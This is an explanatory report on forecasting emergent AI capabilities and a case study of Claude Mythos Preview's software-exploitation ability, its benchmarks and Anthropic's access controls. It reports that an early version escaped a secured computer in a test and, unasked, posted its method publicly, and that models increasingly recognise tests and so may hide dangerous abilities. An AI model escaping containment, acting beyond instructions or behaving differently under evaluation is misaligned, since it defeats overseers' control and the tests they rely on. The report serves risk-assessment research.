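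Hu and colleagues avoided the conversion by measuring tiny success rates directly through repeated attempts. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. They made the forecast in two ways, by fitting a single curve to the whole test and by fitting a curve to each question and averaging the results. The second method also used the loss on the reference answer for questions that small models almost never solved.

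| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series of models | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05 per cent comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, the same method's forecast was 19 per cent too high. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used to make them, and about 2.6 times the compute. The target model still failed at least 94 per cent of the time on every test, so Hu and colleagues predicted the early growth of these abilities, not when they would become reliable.

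Their method also struggled with tasks on which the success rate rose faster as models grew. They suggest that a network may contain several circuits for the same problem, and that its success rate follows whichever circuit works best at that size. To see why this would make forecasts fail, suppose that one circuit succeeds at the rate exp(−5N^−0.1) and another at exp(−20N^−0.5), where N is model size relative to the smallest model.

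| Relative size | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 53% |

A researcher who had only the two smallest models would see the first method and predict 8 per cent for the largest model. Hu and colleagues found that a curve that assumes two circuits fitted their data better than a single power law, but they didn't look for the circuits inside the models and called their own check superficial.

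### Bringing the threshold forward

On a multiple-choice test, guessing hides small successes, so repeated attempts don't help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that still score at chance. When they fine-tuned models on a task, performance began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models. More fine-tuning data shifted that point to even weaker models.

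Their method has three steps:

1. They take saved copies of a small model from different points in pretraining and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data.
2. They fit performance to A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is pretraining loss, B is the starting score and E is the loss at which performance starts to rise. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D through the formula E = k(log D)^α + C, where C is a constant.
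3. They reduce D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is the forecast threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made forecasts using only the copies with 3 billion parameters, then checked them against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, measured in units of loss. They also left out the later copies to find how far ahead the method worked. For MMLU, it could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

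An error of 0.1 in loss can cover a wide range of model sizes. A separate forecast concerned Meta's LLaMA 2 and APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded 0.16 per cent of the time. In that forecast, a loss 0.15 lower than that model's corresponded to about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast.

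Snell and colleagues contrast the reach of their forecasts, about four times the compute, with OpenAI's 1,000 times. The comparison favours OpenAI because the smaller models used to forecast GPT-4's performance could already solve the problems some of the time. Snell and colleagues started almost entirely from models with no visible ability, which is harder and is the case that matters for emergence. But their method needs a set of training examples for the task, and they don't know why it works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model or bring out something already there.

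### Inferring a few underlying skills

Most model families have only three to five sizes, too few to trace a steep curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined 77 public base models from 21 families. It placed them on a scale of skill rather than compute, because families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

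They built the scale from scores on standard benchmarks, using a statistical method that finds the few combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming brought the total to about 97 per cent. Within each family, these skills rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then predicted accuracy on a new task with

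accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three skill scores and the other constants come from fitting weaker models.

They tested the formula on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the arithmetic tasks, they fitted it only to models trained with up to about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly the amount at which GPT-3 had begun to manage three-digit sums. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks, because scores on its maths problems would have made arithmetic too easy to predict. The formula predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. With so many models plotted, the supposed jumps became smooth S-shaped curves.

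Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up. This is the best evidence that some of the abilities in Wei's catalogue were predictable, because they could not have adjusted the formulas to suit models that didn't yet exist.

The method needs some of the weaker models to score at least slightly above chance. It can also depend on test scores from the model being forecast. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, but they used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. Before a model exists, a forecaster must first predict its skill scores from compute, which works only within a family whose training methods stay the same.

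### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Some forecasts fail because of how tests turn probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* traces the problem on multiple-choice tests to how models spread probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It is right if it divides the other 0.6 evenly, because each wrong option gets only 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 would therefore not show whether the model will answer correctly.

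A model's score can fall even as it gives the correct answer more probability. If the correct answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.05 to 0.35, the model goes from right to wrong on that question. This can easily happen because larger models tend to give more probability to all the listed options.

The paper measured the effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks, calculating how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share to 40 per cent. Converting the result to a Brier score changed the share little, and converting it to accuracy lowered it further.

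A continuous metric such as the Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because it still depends on the wrong options. These effects don't cancel out over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer. The paper suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leaves open whether anyone could do this accurately. Those probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude among models that gave the correct answer the same probability.

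### How often a simple trend holds

Successful forecasts could make abilities seem more predictable than they are if researchers mostly publish the tasks that work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Only 18 (39 per cent) showed performance improving along a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

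The trend also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The second study used the same training text but a different number of answer options, among other changes. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

The 39 per cent figure measures how often one simple kind of curve fits, not how often forecasting is possible. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to predict from the flat part of the curve, though Ruan and colleagues predicted several such rises. The data also come from only two research projects. Still, the figure is a reason to check whether performance on a task scales smoothly before assuming that it does.

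How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for one model family and benchmark, forecasts of the pass rate were useful only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's compute. OpenAI's factor of 1,000 for GPT-4 is therefore not a safe general guide.

### Measuring the difficulty of each question

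Exam designers have long used item response theory to estimate a student's ability and each question's difficulty together, with the formula for the chance of success given in the discussion of abilities and tendencies. Truong and colleagues applied this method to scaling. They assume that a model's ability rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, and use the same formula to turn that ability into a chance of success on each question. They measure success on each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option, which carries more information than marking the answer right or wrong.

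Their data covered 6,612 saved copies of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. They used five mixtures to estimate the difficulty of 37,682 questions. For the other 20, they asked each model only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. They aimed to predict, for every pair of mixtures, which would produce the better billion-parameter model.

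The method matched the best traditional forecast on three of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU, and did better than the alternatives on four. On the remaining three it found no useful trend, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the questions all being about equally hard. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), an article from the university's AI institute, emphasises that the method uses more than 99 per cent fewer questions, but that figure leaves out the initial work of measuring the questions.

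The method can also predict scores on hard questions from a model's answers to easy ones. Its use for forecasting emergence is limited because someone must first measure the difficulty of the hard questions on other models. If no model has solved a problem, the data can show only that it is harder than the problems models have solved so far. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians designed these methods.

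### Warning signs during training

All these methods predict the typical model of a given size or skill. They can't predict whether a particular training run will be lucky, and luck mattered a great deal when Zhao and colleagues trained identical networks to add. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when an ability would appear in individual runs by watching for an earlier change inside the network.

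Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and studied when they learned to copy repeated text with induction heads. These heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The earlier head formed a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, or about 15 per cent of the training time. A rule based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

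Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tried it on new runs in three blind tests.

| Change from the original set-up | Runs in which the ability appeared within the forecast interval |
|---|---|
| A wider network and less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

The revision was necessary because other experiments had shown that the delay grows when training is slower. Under the new rule, the ability is forecast to appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the warning sign appears, so a warning at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. Five successes are encouraging but few, since an interval that was right only 55 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of being right all five times.

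To check for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not develop the ability. In one artificial language, the earlier head was useful for another purpose, and it set off the alarm in all ten of these networks. The false alarms disappeared when the test also required early signs of copying. To test any warning sign, a developer would need similar runs in which the ability never appears, but companies usually train a leading model only once.

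The larger obstacle is that Howe knew what to look for, because earlier research had worked out how the induction circuit operates. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. The experiments cover one ability in small models, so they show how to test a warning sign more than they provide one for abilities such as deception or hacking.

### Uncertainty about progress as a whole

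Forecasts for a single ability also depend on how training will change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says it is hard to predict whether capabilities will keep improving at their recent pace. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

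Most of the forecasts described here concern base models, while a growing share of improvement comes from post-training. A curve fitted to pretraining compute cannot account for gains from a new kind of reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a small model's score understates what it can do, a forecast based on that score may predict too late a date for the ability to appear.

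## Classifying the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasts start from an ability that someone has decided to measure, but some important abilities may be by-products of training for something else. Anthropic described the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, as such a by-product when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Largely because of that skill, Anthropic did not release the model to the public and instead gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

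Hacking involves finding flaws in software and exploiting them. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make software do something it should not allow. A model can be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. A month before the announcement, Anthropic's researchers had described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's leading model, in much the same way.

### What Anthropic's statement rules out

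In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published on Anthropic's red-team site, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that the capabilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "Emerged" here does not refer to the model's size. It means that nobody trained for the ability, which is one of the definitions that Rogers and Luccioni listed.

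If the statement is accurate, Anthropic did not set out to teach the model to exploit software, for example by rewarding it for successful break-ins. But its training data could still have included a lot about hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's training and tests, describes the data only briefly, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public internet contains many bug reports, security fixes and tutorials. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit some known flaws, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. They also say language models have an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

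The statement also does not rule out rewards on closely related coding tasks. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to find the faulty code, work out what triggers it and check that the repair holds. Training on such repairs would therefore teach much of what an attacker needs to know. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic has not published the tasks it rewarded, and outsiders cannot inspect them.

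*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further than Anthropic's statement, reporting that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The statement leaves open that the model could have practised repairing thousands of security flaws, which is a security-related task. The hacking ability is best described as directly trained in part, because the model had almost certainly read about exploits and practised related skills, but Anthropic says it did not train the model for exploitation itself.

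### Success on flaws that nobody had reported

Carlini and colleagues tested the model mainly on unknown flaws, to rule out remembered solutions. They report that it found and exploited such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human review and automated testing had missed another for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video.

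The model needed many attempts. Anthropic ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. This approach, like the repeated attempts allowed in pass@k, depends on a reliable way to check the results. Existing software can automatically confirm that a flaw is real for the kind Anthropic mostly looked for.

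There is similar evidence for exploitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Reports of the real attacks on these contracts first appeared after all the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation. In a separate test, it wrote a more reliable exploit for an old browser flaw than any publicly known one. One of the test's designers had privately discussed the approach it used with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

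The model therefore went beyond its training examples, though perhaps not very far. Carlini and colleagues say it used well-understood techniques, and that only the flaws it found and some of the combinations were new. They add that most human experts work the same way. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture also combined known methods.

### Whether the ability was a jump

On most measures of exploitation, Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier. The table includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model independently. "Full control" means the model could run any code in the program it attacked.

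| Test | Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox browser | Working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 known flaws | Flaws exploited as intended | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 known browser flaws | Flaws that gave full control | 0 | 21 |
| AISI's simulated company network | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| AISI's simulated company network | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

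The Firefox result, which looks like the clearest jump, is narrower than it appears from the numbers. The *System Card* describes a test with 250 attempts in which nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across both versions, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences.

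The AISI results show how much the choice of metric matters. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the company network as a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. On average, however, it got only six steps further than Opus 4.6. Suppose that each step has the same chance p of success and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

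p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

If every step is equally hard, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step and a 21 per cent chance of completing all 32. An average of 22 implies a success rate of about 97.6 per cent per step and a 46 per cent chance of completing them all. Halving the failure rate per step would more than double the rate of complete attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty, and ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but the first complete attack could have come from a fairly modest improvement.

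Tests that give partial credit also show earlier progress. ExploitBench divides the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities. According to Cheng and colleagues, every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further inside the browser's defences, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past them. Carlini and colleagues tested models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the resulting crashes on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It reached the highest level ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did.

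Even so, the choice of metric probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On ExploitGym, the number of flaws exploited rose tenfold between models released two months apart. The broadest comparison is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). On that trend, models would have reached its level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

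Epoch AI found much less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Across all the evidence, Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

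The simulated network in AISI's independent tests had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But the model's results kept improving up to the largest amount of computing that AISI allowed, so they may understate what it can do.

### Why "at scale" is hard to apply

Showing that a capability is emergent at scale requires comparing smaller and larger models trained in similar ways, so being ahead of the trend over time is not enough. Mythos Preview appears to be larger than Opus 4.6. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it costs about five times as much to use, and infers that it may be about five times as large. Price is indirect evidence of size, and Anthropic has not published the size of either model.

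The two models also differ in more than size. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some of the most capable then available. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos Preview may have used more, since Kaplan says only "most".

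Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines "algorithmic progress" broadly, as anything that reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, including better data. A company could therefore make "algorithmic progress" in hacking by adding more worked examples of debugging, which would count as direct training in this classification.

If a new model has five times the parameters of its predecessor and a better training method, comparing the two cannot show which change produced a new ability. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a model of Opus 4.6's size with the newer method and a model of Mythos Preview's size with the older one. It has published no such comparison, and the cost of training models this large makes one unlikely.

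The available evidence suggests that both size and training contributed to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. According to Epoch AI, an early saved copy was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing partners received in April was much stronger. Copies from the same training run have the same number of parameters, so further training must have produced the difference. Opus 4.8, a later model, scored 16.6 per cent on a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.8 is smaller, as its place in Anthropic's range suggests, newer methods alone did not make up for its size. But the two models may also have had different security training, so this is only weak evidence that size mattered.

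Anthropic's general benchmarks also showed an unusually large gain. The *System Card* estimates that the company's models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where the two periods are divided. The estimate is very uncertain because few existing tests are hard enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but keeps the details secret. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 may come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which seems to have produced a similar acceleration at OpenAI in 2024. If that is right, the faster progress reflects a change in training more than growth in model size.

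Exploitation at this level is therefore new and goes beyond the training examples, but it is unknown whether it is emergent at scale. The result could also be luck, since it comes from a single training run.

### What the origin changes in a risk assessment

An exploit can do the same damage however the model learned to write it. The origin of the hacking ability matters for deciding how to remove it and when to test for it, and for predicting who else is likely to develop it.

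If a dangerous ability came entirely from deliberate training, a developer could stop that training. A by-product of coding skill is harder to remove, because a model that could still read, write and repair software would keep much of what supports it. In a partly similar case, Briakou and colleagues found that their larger model translated almost as well without translated sentences in its training data. Nobody has published a similar experiment on Mythos Preview, so it is unclear how much of its hacking ability would survive if Anthropic removed all security material from its training data. Removing that material could also make the model worse at repairing flaws, which Project Glasswing needs it to do.

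Anthropic relied instead on controlling access and monitoring use. Its monitoring separates uses that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms, from those that serve both attackers and defenders, such as looking for flaws. For models on general release, the company planned to block the first kind and many of the riskier uses of the second. These controls don't require removing the ability, but they work only while the developer controls the model, and would do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download and modify.

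An ability that arises as a by-product of coding training is also more likely to appear in other companies' models. A competitor can decide not to train its models to attack software, but leading developers are unlikely to stop improving their models' coding. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the ability is not unique to Anthropic's models, though they don't show that OpenAI's model acquired it as a by-product.

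Developers therefore need to test for dangerous abilities they never tried to produce. General coding tests would not have been enough, because Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Anthropic noticed the change because it routinely ran separate tests of exploitation. The company's safety commitments, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. A developer that tested only for the abilities named in such a policy, or only for those it had trained, could have missed the most important one, exploitation.

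Companies also need to test a model before their own staff start using it. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. In a later test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it began using them. Posting the details reflected the model's tendencies, but it could do so only because it was able to escape.

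The size of a training run is a poor substitute for testing. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that rules covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss some highly capable ones. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more models, but better training methods could eventually produce the same abilities with even less compute.

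Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set shared limits on how quickly they advance. Kaplan supports sharing such data but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement in hacking, two models with the same pretraining loss could pose very different risks.
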